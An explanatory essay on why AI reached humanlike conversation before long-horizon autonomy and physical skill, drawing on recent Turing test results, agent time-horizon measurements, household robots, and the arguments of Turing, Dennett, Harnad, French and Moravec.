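# Why AI reached humanlike conversation before autonomy and physical skill

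## The three capabilities and the order in which they arrived

Artificial intelligence reached humanlike conversation before it could work alone for long or handle objects as people do. In March 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported an experiment in which judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then said which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time. That model could not have done a week of office work unsupervised. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, found that leading models of that year, such as OpenAI's o3, succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around 110 minutes. Doing the laundry was further off still. In October 2026, Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in Robohub's *Humanoid robots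 can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot reliably handles the whole job, from carrying the basket to the machine through sorting, drying, folding and ironing.

Many researchers and philosophers had expected a different order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives a late example in a passage on the state of the field around 2020. It judges GPT-3 to be nowhere near passing for human because GPT-3 "neither perceives nor acts", and suggests that later models might pass if they could also perceive and act. GPT-4.5, a descendant of GPT-3, later passed for human without having a body.

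### Humanlike conversation

Humanlike conversation is text dialogue that human judges cannot reliably tell from a person's in a test with a stated length, topic and set of judges. The definition includes these conditions because a program might pass as human in five minutes of small talk with a student but fail in an hour with a suspicious expert.

The usual check for humanlike conversation is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 as the "imitation game". A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, one a person and one a machine, then decides which is which. The machine succeeds if the judge gets it wrong. Some experimenters run a simpler two-party version, in which the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it was human. The three-party version is probably harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it with a real person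 and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. A judge who guesses at random will pick the machine as the human half the time, so 50% is the baseline for judging the machine's success rate.

GPT-4.5 met the definition in the 2025 experiment, with lay judges and a five-minute limit, when its instructions told it to write like a withdrawn 19-year-old who uses slang and keeps replies short. Without that persona, its score fell to 36%. A year earlier, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran the two-party version in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which is close to chance, but they called real people human 67% of the time, so they were still picking up some difference. The researchers counted the result as a pass of the two-party test, but it falls just short of the stricter definition used here.

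GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which engineers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions. To answer a message, the surrounding program feeds the conversation so far into the network, which returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program picks one, adds it to the conversation and repeats these steps until the reply is complete. Older chatbots worked differently. ELIZA, from the 1960s, follows hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA in the 2025 experiment to check that the judges were paying attention, and the judges took it for the human in 23% of its games.

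### Autonomy

Autonomy is completing a task of many steps without human help, including noticing and fixing one's own errors. Fixing errors matters because small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time but never fixes its errors, and a single error ruins the task. It will finish a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Errors compound much less in conversation, because one clumsy reply seldom ruins the next.

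Most systems that attempt such tasks are agents. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. A program gives the model a goal, and the model, which still works by predicting text, writes a command, perhaps to open a file or run a test. The program executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another command.

METR expresses how much agents can do as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Because the horizon measures human time, an agent with a two-hour horizon may take ten minutes or all night to finish a two-hour task.

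An agent shows autonomy when, for example, it finishes unaided a research task that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own November 2026 figure that its agents did this on 46% of such tasks. Each success counts as autonomy, even though the agents are not yet dependable on tasks of that length. An agent whose work a colleague must then correct does not meet the definition, however long it ran by itself. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

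### Physical skill

Physical skill is perceiving, moving and handling objects in ordinary surroundings. Its two parts, locomotion (getting from place to place) and manipulation (doing things with the hands), progressed at different speeds. Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid robot, ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, well under Usain Bolt's 9.58. Running that fast is hard, but as Fung points out in the Robohub article, the track is predictable and the finish line does not change shape. A T-shirt changes shape when one corner is lifted, and a sleeve may be hidden under a towel. People deal with this without thinking. The part of Moravec's paradox that concerns robots is that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines.

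A home robot called Memo, from the American company Sunday, meets the definition for one chore. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, relates that Memo folded 1,860 garments over 121 jobs in 20 homes that were new to it, with no remote control for 99.8% of the working time. (Readers of the company's announcement asked whether it could also iron or make a bed.)

Another home robot, Neo, also attempts laundry, but *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) notes that a person in a virtual-reality headset may be steering it. The two robots could look much alike to someone watching, but when Neo is steered this way, a person does the perceiving and deciding, and the robot supplies only the arms.

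### What a milestone forecast is

A milestone is a defined capability whose arrival date someone forecasts, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee. In an early example, Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the right party after five minutes. This forecast is checkable because it has a date, a duration and a threshold.

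Turing's threshold is also lower than people tend to remember. A machine meets it by winning 30% of the time, which leaves judges right 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 without its persona, at 36%, meets the threshold while still losing clearly to real people. ELIZA, at 23%, falls short. Details like this can determine whether a forecast counts as having come true and whether one milestone came before another.

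Modern forecasters usually give probabilities. A forecaster whose median year for a milestone is 2035 thinks it is as likely to arrive by the end of 2035 as after it, so the median is also called the "50% date". Surveys often report the median of many people's 50% dates, which can hide disagreements of decades between individuals. Two medians also don't amount to a firm prediction about order. A forecaster whose medians are 2030 for laundry and 2033 for conversation thinks laundry is more likely to come first, but may still give the reverse order a 40% chance.

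Forecasters can also fix the date and predict the capability. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra did this in January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She reviewed the forecast less than two months later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By early March, Anthropic's new model Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, although the estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours). In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, roughly the top of Cotra's range, with a month of the year left.

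### Three senses of "arrived"

People mean different things when they say a capability has arrived. One meaning is first demonstration, when the capability has worked at least once where others could see it. By that standard, conversation arrived early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program named PC Therapist convinced half its judges that it was human in 1991, Cleverbot did better in 2011, and Eugene Goostman made headlines by convincing a third in 2014. All three trials were very small and gave no strong reason to expect the same result from an average judge on another day. Robotics produces many such demonstrations. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows a humanoid robot, directed by a language model, tidying a kitchen it had never been in. That is a real achievement, but it is still far from a robot that can reliably tidy kitchens.

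Reliable performance means succeeding repeatedly, at a stated rate, under conditions that vary as they do in real life. The required success rate makes a large difference. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which give a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The setting matters as much. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the length of task that agents handled in OpenAI's own daily work. At 80% success, the benchmark figure was 33 times as long.

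A technology can become widely used before it is reliable, because use also depends on price, habit and law. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had a mass audience long before any model passed a three-party Turing test.

Whether autonomy or physical skill came first can depend on whether "came" refers to reliability or to use. Towel folding and research by AI agents, as both stood in November 2026, are an example. The French company Gobano Robotics ran a robot for an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, where, DeGeurin reports, it folded towels with a 99.5% success rate and corrected its own mistakes, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, so the robot was more reliable. But the agents were far ahead in use. They were everyday equipment at OpenAI, where some researchers ran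 up $23,000 a day in agent costs, while the laundry robots on sale to households cost thousands of dollars and suited early adopters. The comparison is lopsided, since the robot repeated one short job on one kind of object and the agents got a new problem each time. But forecasters' lists of milestones contain many equally lopsided pairs, and people who disagree about which milestone came first are often using different senses of "came".

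### Timeline to December 2026

| Date | Capability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Conversation | Turing describes the imitation game and forecasts success in about fifty years |
| 1966 | Conversation | Joseph Weizenbaum publishes ELIZA |
| 1991 | Conversation | PC Therapist fools half the judges in a small contest |
| 2014 | Conversation | Eugene Goostman fools a third of its judges |
| November 2022 | Conversation | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
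| May 2024 | Conversation | GPT-4 comes close to people in a two-party test |
| March 2025 | Conversation | GPT-4.5 passes a three-party test |
| 2025 | Autonomy | GPT-5 reaches a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours |
| Early 2026 | Autonomy | Claude Opus 4.6 reaches about 12 hours |
| September 2026 | Physical skill | A humanoid guided by a language model tidies an unfamiliar kitchen |
| By October 2026 | Physical skill | A humanoid outruns the human 100-metre record |
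| November 2026 | Autonomy | The best models finish some tasks that take a person a working week |
| November 2026 | Physical skill | Gobano reports its robot's 18-hour shift folding towels |
| December 2026 | Physical skill | Sunday reports Memo's results from 20 homes |

About twenty months separate GPT-4.5's pass from the first week-long tasks. That is short compared with the seventy-five years since Turing's paper, but it still leaves open why conversation came first, despite serious arguments that it needed everything else, and what the order shows about capabilities still to come. If autonomy or physical skill had been a prerequisite of conversation, a machine that passed for human would have proved that the other capability was already there. GPT-4.5's pass did not prove this. Conversation might still be an indicator that makes the other capabilities likelier without guaranteeing them,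 and a forecaster would want to know how much likelier.

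## Why conversation was expected to need everything else, 1948 to 1990

Turing was among the first to suspect that a machine would need a body to learn a language. In 1948, two years before he described the imitation game, he wrote a report called *Intelligent Machinery* for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In it he considered building an artificial person with cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands, and letting it roam the countryside to educate itself. He thought this was probably the sure way to get a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical. So he turned to what a machine might do with a brain and almost no body, and listed five fields: games such as chess, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

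He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of the five because it is the most human. But he doubted that such a machine could do this, since learning languages seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement.

### Turing's forecasts of 1950 and 1952

By 1950 Turing had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, and *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* made conversation the test of a thinking machine. He liked typed questions and answers partly because they can cover almost any field of human endeavour. His interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of two numbers and a chess move. He also thought that typing draws "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, so that nobody marks a machine down for lacking human skin.

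These two attractions are in tension, because a judge who can ask about anything can ask about riding a bicycle, and then the body may matter. Much of the later argument is about whether the body matters.

Turing may have noticed the difficulty himself. He guessed that the brain stores between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, mostly visual impressions, and that a machine could play the imitation game well with 10^9, about half of what the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* holds. But he added "at any rate against a blind man", presumably because a sighted opponent could draw on visual memories the machine would lack.

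He also estimated that sixty programmers, working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day, would need about fifty years to write such a program by hand. He wanted something faster, so he proposed a simple "child machine" that people would teach. The machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. Two years earlier he had treated missing senses and limbs as a serious obstacle to learning a language, but they no longer worried him much. Helen Keller, deaf and blind from early childhood, had shown that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

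Turing had not quite dropped the older view that tied language to the sense organs, though. The paper ends by suggesting two ways to start. Researchers could begin with a very abstract activity such as chess, or they could give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and wanted people to try both. In his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), Jack Copeland recalls a complaint by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted to build bodies first, that AI researchers had long ignored the second approach. Language models later took a third approach, learning language from text without sense organs.

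Turing's fifty-year forecast about five-minute games comes from the same paper. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he gave a much later date for a game with "no questions barred", as the mathematician Max Newman put it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, quotes him as saying it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance.

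The two forecasts probably concern different tests. In 1950 a machine had to win only three short games in ten. In the broadcast, according to the abstract of *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury. The jury would judge many times, sometimes dealing with a real man, and the machine would have to fool a "considerable proportion" of its members. Turing may have grown more cautious in two years. But if he meant both forecasts, he thought at least half a century might separate a machine that passes in a short chat from one that withstands thorough questioning. GPT-4.5's pass in 2025 came almost exactly midway between his two dates.

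### Dennett's quick-probe assumption

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the clearest argument for taking success in conversation as proof of much else in "Can Machines Think?", a chapter published in 1985. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, a note to an early internet discussion list, reports Dennett's complaint that people had misunderstood and misused the Turing test. Dennett thought Turing meant the test to end a fruitless argument about the word "think", not to propose a contest. His foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008) calls it a "conversation-stopper" because Turing had named a feat so hard that nobody could reasonably deny thought to a machine that managed it.

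For the feat to be that hard, a short interview has to stand in for a much longer examination. Dennett called this the quick-probe assumption, meaning that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. He compared it to quickly testing whether a city is great by checking that a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish, all on the same day. None of these makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them will almost certainly have theatres, universities and good bookshops too.

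Set out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. The judge may raise any subject and follow up any answer.
2. Nobody can prepare all the answers in advance, because there are too many possible conversations.
3. A machine that keeps answering well must therefore be using general knowledge and reasoning.
4. General knowledge and reasoning would also let the machine do a great many other intelligent things.

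The claim about preparing answers is sound. If a judge has only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, ten turns allow 10^30 different conversations, far too many to store. Copeland discusses Claude Shannon and John McCarthy's 1956 objection that a machine with a complete dictionary of replies could pass without thinking. Such a machine is conceivable, but nobody could build it. Newman had made a similar point about chess in the 1952 broadcast, saying that a program that analysed every possible game would be easy to write but would take "thousands of millions of years" to run.

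Language models also support the claim about general knowledge. GPT-4.5, which passed for human, does not look its replies up in a list, and it can also explain tax rules and write working code. Dennett was right to expect many other abilities to come with conversation. But the last step of the argument fails, because physical skill and autonomy were largely missing. A model can describe how to fold a shirt without being able to fold one. It can also answer a hundred separate questions well and still fail at a job of a hundred steps that depend on one another.

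Dennett's defenders can reply that the judges of 2025 did not carry out the kind of probe he had in mind, which is a good reply as far as the test scores go. ELIZA, which does little more than turn a person's remarks back into questions, fooled some of the judges, so five minutes with them was a poor sample of a machine's abilities. GPT-4.5 also owed much of its score to its persona, which added nothing to its abilities. Dennett had foreseen this kind of problem when he noted that a small town could get onto his list of great cities by hiring some musicians and a cook and renting a cheap Rembrandt.

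It is harder to blame the judges for being amateurs, because Turing wanted amateurs. Big Questions Online's *How Did Alan Turing Propose to Test Whether a Computer Can Think?* quotes his stipulation that they "should not be expert about machines". That leaves the length of the interview to blame, which Turing fixed only for his forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the duration, the number of exchanges and the pass mark as adjustable parts of the test. Dennett's *Turing’s Brainchild*, a later introduction to Turing's paper, praises the test for working like the net on a basketball hoop, which turns shaky judgments into indisputable results. The comparison is awkward if the test is adjustable, because a basketball hoop has a regulation height. People have also disputed what the test's results show. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Why I still think Turing’s insight matters*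 (2025) describes a *Nature* article on how language models had killed the test, and objects that many of the people quoted there used the occasion to dismiss Turing's whole idea.

A longer interview would make Dennett's assumption more plausible, at least for autonomy. Over a year, a judge could ask both partners to learn Welsh, write a novel or keep a club's accounts, all by typing. A machine that managed these would certainly have autonomy, but only because the judge had tested for it directly. Physical skill is different, because a judge who sees only text can't watch either partner handle an object, however long the interview lasts. To infer physical skill from conversation, one has to argue that a machine without a body would write something that revealed it was a machine.

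### Harnad's grounding argument

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued just that. He had held since the late 1980s that manipulating symbols is not enough for having a mind, however sensible the output looks. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad (2001) calls the ordinary Turing test T2, the "pen-pal" version, in which the machine exchanges only words. The next level is T3, the robotic version, which he had earlier called the Total Turing Test. To pass T3, a machine must do everything a person can do in the world, including recognising and handling objects, so well that nobody could tell it from a person by its behaviour. It need not look human. T3 includes T2, since writing letters is one of the things people do.

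Harnad's argument starts from grounding, the connection between words and what they refer to. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up word after word without learning what any of them means. Harnad thinks a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that its words mean something only because the people reading them supply the meaning. He draws on the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined following a program's instructions by hand and producing perfect replies in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

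From there the argument needs four steps to reach robots:

1. Words need a direct connection to things, because other words and a reader's interpretation are not enough.
2. Making that connection takes senses and the ability to act.
3. Writing to people about real things for a lifetime draws on the connection.
4. So a machine with a person's full capacity to write letters would need much of a robot's capacity too.

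The step about writing letters matters most for the order in which capabilities arrive, and Harnad supports it with examples. A pen pal might enclose a photograph, or simply a blue object, and ask for comments. A computer without sensors would be stuck. Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, a line-by-line commentary on Turing's paper, adds that a pen pal might ask whether the moon is visible tonight, or how one goes about digging up truffles. He also asks whether anyone could anticipate, in words alone, all the practical details of seeing and handling things that a curious correspondent might bring up. (He rejects Turing's use of Helen Keller too. She was deaf and blind, but she had a body and could touch things.)

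Harnad hedged, writing that *perhaps* no program alone could sustain a lifetime's correspondence. In his view, either no program could do it or one that did would still have no mind. A critic could fairly call this convenient, because a program that managed the correspondence would not refute his view about minds. Its success would, however, mean that conversation was no longer evidence of robotic ability. Only the claim about what a bodiless program can write is useful for forecasting, and language models have cast doubt on that claim.

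The 2008 commentary contains a defence against that pressure and a forecast that now looks wrong. The defence is that short tests never counted. Harnad thought that programs of the time could already meet Turing's five-minute, 70% standard, but he considered this meaningless because science is not the art of fooling most people some of the time. He required the machine to be indistinguishable from a person to anyone, for a lifetime if need be. He had said much the same in 2001, so he did not raise his standard in response to ChatGPT.

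Harnad did not expect a purely digital computer even to "give a good showing" in conversations that draw heavily on the senses, however rich the database people gave it in advance. Language models trained on text do give a good showing. They can explain why a wet towel is harder to fold than a dry one, because many people who have handled wet towels have written about them. Nobody knows whether such second-hand knowledge would be enough for forty years of letters, but it is enough for much longer conversations than Harnad thought likely.

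The photograph is a more interesting case, because many language models now accept images. Harnad anticipated this, arguing that a machine that can process pictures is a computer plus sensors, and no longer just a computer. This is reasonable for a machine with its own camera, but less convincing for a picture sent by email, which reaches the machine as a string of numbers from somebody else's camera. Even if he is right about pictures, the example supports only a need for sight, not for physical skill. It gives no reason to think that a good pen pal must be able to dig up a truffle, as opposed to having read how people do it.

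### French's subcognitive questions

Robert French, another cognitive scientist, thought Harnad's robotic test was unnecessary because a good interrogator could detect the missing body through typed questions. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he agreed with Turing that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but denied that anyone could build one in the foreseeable future. He argued that only something that had lived in the world as people do, falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries, could pass.

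French illustrated this with a story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide to certify something as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can certainly fly, but helicopters, bats and even albatrosses fail, because the test only detects flying like a seagull. French thought the Turing test similarly detects human intelligence in particular, so a machine could be extremely intelligent and still fail it. He was the firmest of the three about the order, because in his view machines might do all sorts of intelligent work long before one could pass for a person in conversation.

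His evidence is a set of questions he called subcognitive, meaning the answers depend on unconscious associations. Some rely on reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", and an interrogator could check whether a candidate shows the same pattern. French expected critics to call this unfair, so he also designed questions that look ordinary.

The day before the test, the interrogator asks a group of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible the invented word "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. Nobody can look the word up. Its sound brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly". It also brings to mind "ugly", but even that is endearing in a child's toy, as it is in the story of the Ugly Duckling. So "Flugly" gets a high rating as a teddy bear's name. For the film star, a different mix of associations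 dominates, and the name seems absurd.

The next day the interrogator puts the same questions to the two hidden candidates and compares their ratings with the group's averages. Suppose the averages were 8 for the bear and 1 for the film star. A candidate who answers 7 and 2 is off by a total of 2 points, and one who answers 5 and 5 is off by 7. People's ratings vary, so French suggests asking fifty to a hundred questions rather than relying on one. The candidate closer to the averages is almost certainly the human.

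Banning made-up words would not help the machine, because French's interrogator could still ask how good dry leaves are as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but anyone who has seen children play in a pile of them will make the connection. Turing's imaginary dialogue relies on the same kind of knowledge when the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

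French argues that people answer these questions from a vast network of associations, some strong and some weak, built up over a lifetime in a human body and a human culture. There is virtually no other way to acquire this network, he argues, because the possible combinations are endless and no programmer could enter them all. He imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways differently, so its associations would differ, and a patient interrogator could discover this through typed questions. If he is right, Turing's sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities does not exist.

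The weak part is the claim that there is no other way to get the associations. The computer scientist Peter Turney challenged it long before language models worked well. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) used a simple program, PMI-IR, to answer French's kind of question. The program searches the web for words that appear near each other more often than chance would explain, and treats them as associated. It could therefore draw on the experience of people who had climbed into a pile of leaves and written web pages, without having any such experience itself. Turney concluded that "a disembodied computer can answer subcognitive questions".

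French and Christophe Labiouse replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*. They showed that PMI-IR, which searched 350 million pages, failed even on simple subcognitive questions because it ignored context and how the things in a question relate to each other. They also argued that even if the program could answer many such questions, a clever interrogator would still identify it as a machine. Their criticism of PMI-IR seems right, but it does not apply to language models, which use context and so consider "Flugly" together with the teddy bear. Only the argument about a clever interrogator still applies to them.

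In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French went further than he had in 1990, arguing that the test was too hard for any machine that was not a "physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of ourselves". GPT-4.5 is not such a copy, but it passed a five-minute test with ordinary judges, so his claim holds only if that doesn't count as the Turing test. In *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he proposed setting the test aside and accepting the computer as a valid interlocutor and a sophisticated source of information, which is close to how people now use chatbots. He was also struck by how much data machines could use by then, including a recording of 85% of one child's waking life from birth to the age of three.

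The short-test defence works differently for French than for Harnad, because French's method does not need a lifetime. A judge could just fit fifty ratings into five minutes, at six seconds each, and French says he kept the number of questions small with Turing's five minutes in mind. But his method does need a judge who arrives with a table of average ratings. The judges who talked to GPT-4.5 had no such table, so their verdicts do not show whether French's questions would have identified it as a machine.

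Even a prepared judge might pick the machine. French's rule selects the candidate whose answers are closest to the human average, but most people have a few odd opinions that move them away from it. A model trained on the writing of millions of people could well come closer to the average than the person it is competing with. The judge could instead look for answers that are suspiciously typical, but that would be a different test, and a machine could prepare for it by adding some odd opinions of its own. She would also need new questions, because French's paper, including its remarks on "Flugly" and dry leaves, has been online for years and is probably in the models' training data.

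## Moravec's paradox and the plan to build bodies first, 1987 to 1999

While Harnad and French were arguing that good conversation needs a body, robot builders were finding it hard to give machines useful bodies. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known account of this difficulty in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox.

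People now often cite the paradox to explain why chatbots came before household robots. But the people who first stated it did not expect chatbots to come first, and most of them considered conversation a hard problem.

### What the robot builders had seen

Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that these programs could collect information directly from the world. The results were a shock because the reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best arm programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely. Moravec rated the arm programs far below a six-month-old child.

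A good camera image reaches the computer as about a million numbers, one for the shade of each point, and nothing in the list marks where a teacup ends and the table begins. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) explains that early programmers used bright cubical blocks on a dark tabletop instead of teacups, and even then the program grabbed one only with luck. Moravec's own robot, the Stanford Cart, crossed cluttered rooms in one-metre steps. Its computer processed the camera images for about 15 minutes before each step, so crossing a large room took about five hours, which was also how long the batteries lasted.

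By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized chess computers that ranked among the world's top hundred players, but a person had to type in the moves. Moravec wrote that roboticists could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine to find and move the pieces.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had come to a similar view at MIT. In the late 1960s he and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to make a robot that could play with children's blocks. According to *Examining the Society of Mind*, its task was to look at a structure through cameras and build a copy. Minsky described the work in "Easy Things Are Hard", a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Over several years the team wrote hundreds of small programs, first to find the edges of blocks, then to recognise the robot's own hand, check by touch that things were where they appeared to be, and confirm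 that each planned step had happened.

One complication, unrelated to seeing or grasping, was that the robot had to avoid taking blocks out of the tower it was building to use them higher up. To a person this is common sense, but Minsky thought such foresight might depend on thousands or even millions of small mental processes. He concluded that many everyday problems are more complicated than the puzzles adults find hard, and that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

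Minsky's version of the paradox is broader than the one in *Mind Children*. Moravec contrasted reasoning with perception and movement, while Minsky contrasted what people notice themselves doing with what they do without noticing. Most people chat without noticing how they do it, so by Minsky's rule conversation should be very hard for machines.

### Evolution as the explanation

Moravec thought evolution explained the paradox. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved badly tended to die, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at seeing and moving. People overlook these skills because everyone has them, and so do most animals. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly, so a computer does not have to be very good to match people at it.

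Moravec's clearest case is arithmetic, which people do slowly because evolution never wired their brains for it. He recalls William Shanks, who spent several years working out pi by hand to 707 digits and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer passed a billion digits. Yet Moravec estimated in 1984 that one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding circuit, could do a thousand sums a second.

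Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who complained that AI researchers had neglected bodies, drew a bolder conclusion from the same evolutionary history. In *Intelligence without Representation*, written in 1987 and published in 1991, he dated single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, fish to about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago and writing to within the last 5,000 years. Because creatures that sense and move had taken nearly all of that time to evolve, Brooks took sensing and moving to be the hard part. He thought language, problem solving and reason would all be "pretty simple" once a machine could get around in a changing world and react to it.

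Brooks expected language to be simple only after someone had built the body. His argument therefore puts physical skill first and conversation later, perhaps not much later, though it can be misread as a forecast that machines would soon talk. Language models learned to converse without that first stage. This may support his hunch that language is easier than it looks, but it is strong evidence against his account of what language depends on.

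Moravec's timeline is also weaker evidence than it seems. An ability may evolve late because it is hard to reach, or because it is easy but only once its foundations exist. Counting how many times the ability evolved might help separate these explanations. Moravec had used that kind of evidence in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) to argue that moderate intelligence cannot require improbable leaps, because it arose separately in octopuses, birds and mammals. Eyes also evolved many times. Human language, as far as anyone knows, evolved once, which would make it look harder than sight.

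Both men thought researchers should start with robots. Moravec wanted robots that travel, because a travelling machine keeps meeting situations its programmer did not foresee. He imagined sending a robot down a corridor to fetch a cup from behind the third door. Garish posters cover the second door, so the robot fails to recognise it, miscounts, and turns through the fourth door, which leads to a staircase. A separate program that constantly checks for drops must then take over and back the robot away. Moravec hoped that solving many such problems would gradually lead researchers to common sense. He did not rule out starting from reasoning programs instead, and thought the two approaches would most likely meet in the middle.

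The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected to the whole plan in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), a reply to Brooks. He argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for studying complete agents in real surroundings. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them cost far less. Language-model agents now do most of their work in environments like these. But Etzioni's argument was about where to do research, and it implied nothing about whether machines would talk before they could use their hands.

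### The retina calculation

To put dates on his plan, Moravec needed to know how much computing a brain does. He started with the retina, because biologists understood its circuits fairly well and because he had spent years writing programs that did a similar job for robots. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The version in *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) goes like this:

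1. The retina watches about a million small regions of the image. In each it detects an edge or a movement about 10 times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. Efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for one detection. Ten million times 100 is a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain weighs about 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuitry about 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million MIPS.

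Moravec judged that a typical personal computer of 1999 was at least a million times too weak. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, which would take twenty years if computers doubled in power every year, as they had in the 1990s, or forty years at the older rate of once every two years. He allowed thirty or forty years and forecast a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

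Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had risen a hundredfold over his career. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he had compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about a trillion operations a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons, and got 10 trillion. For his later book *Robot* he scaled by volume instead, since brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 100 trillion, or 100 million MIPS. That last tenfold increase hardly changed his predicted date for the hardware. In the 1980s he had expected a $10,000 computer to reach his target by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to reach the higher target by about 2030, because prices had fallen faster than he had assumed. A tenfold error amounts to only three or four doublings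 of computing power, so a rough estimate for the brain can still give a reasonable date for the hardware.

It is less clear that the retina is a fair sample of the brain. Moravec himself called extrapolating from one to the other risky in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). He had checked his estimate against chess in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was as powerful at chess as a general-purpose computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so the comparison mostly shows that the estimate was not absurd.

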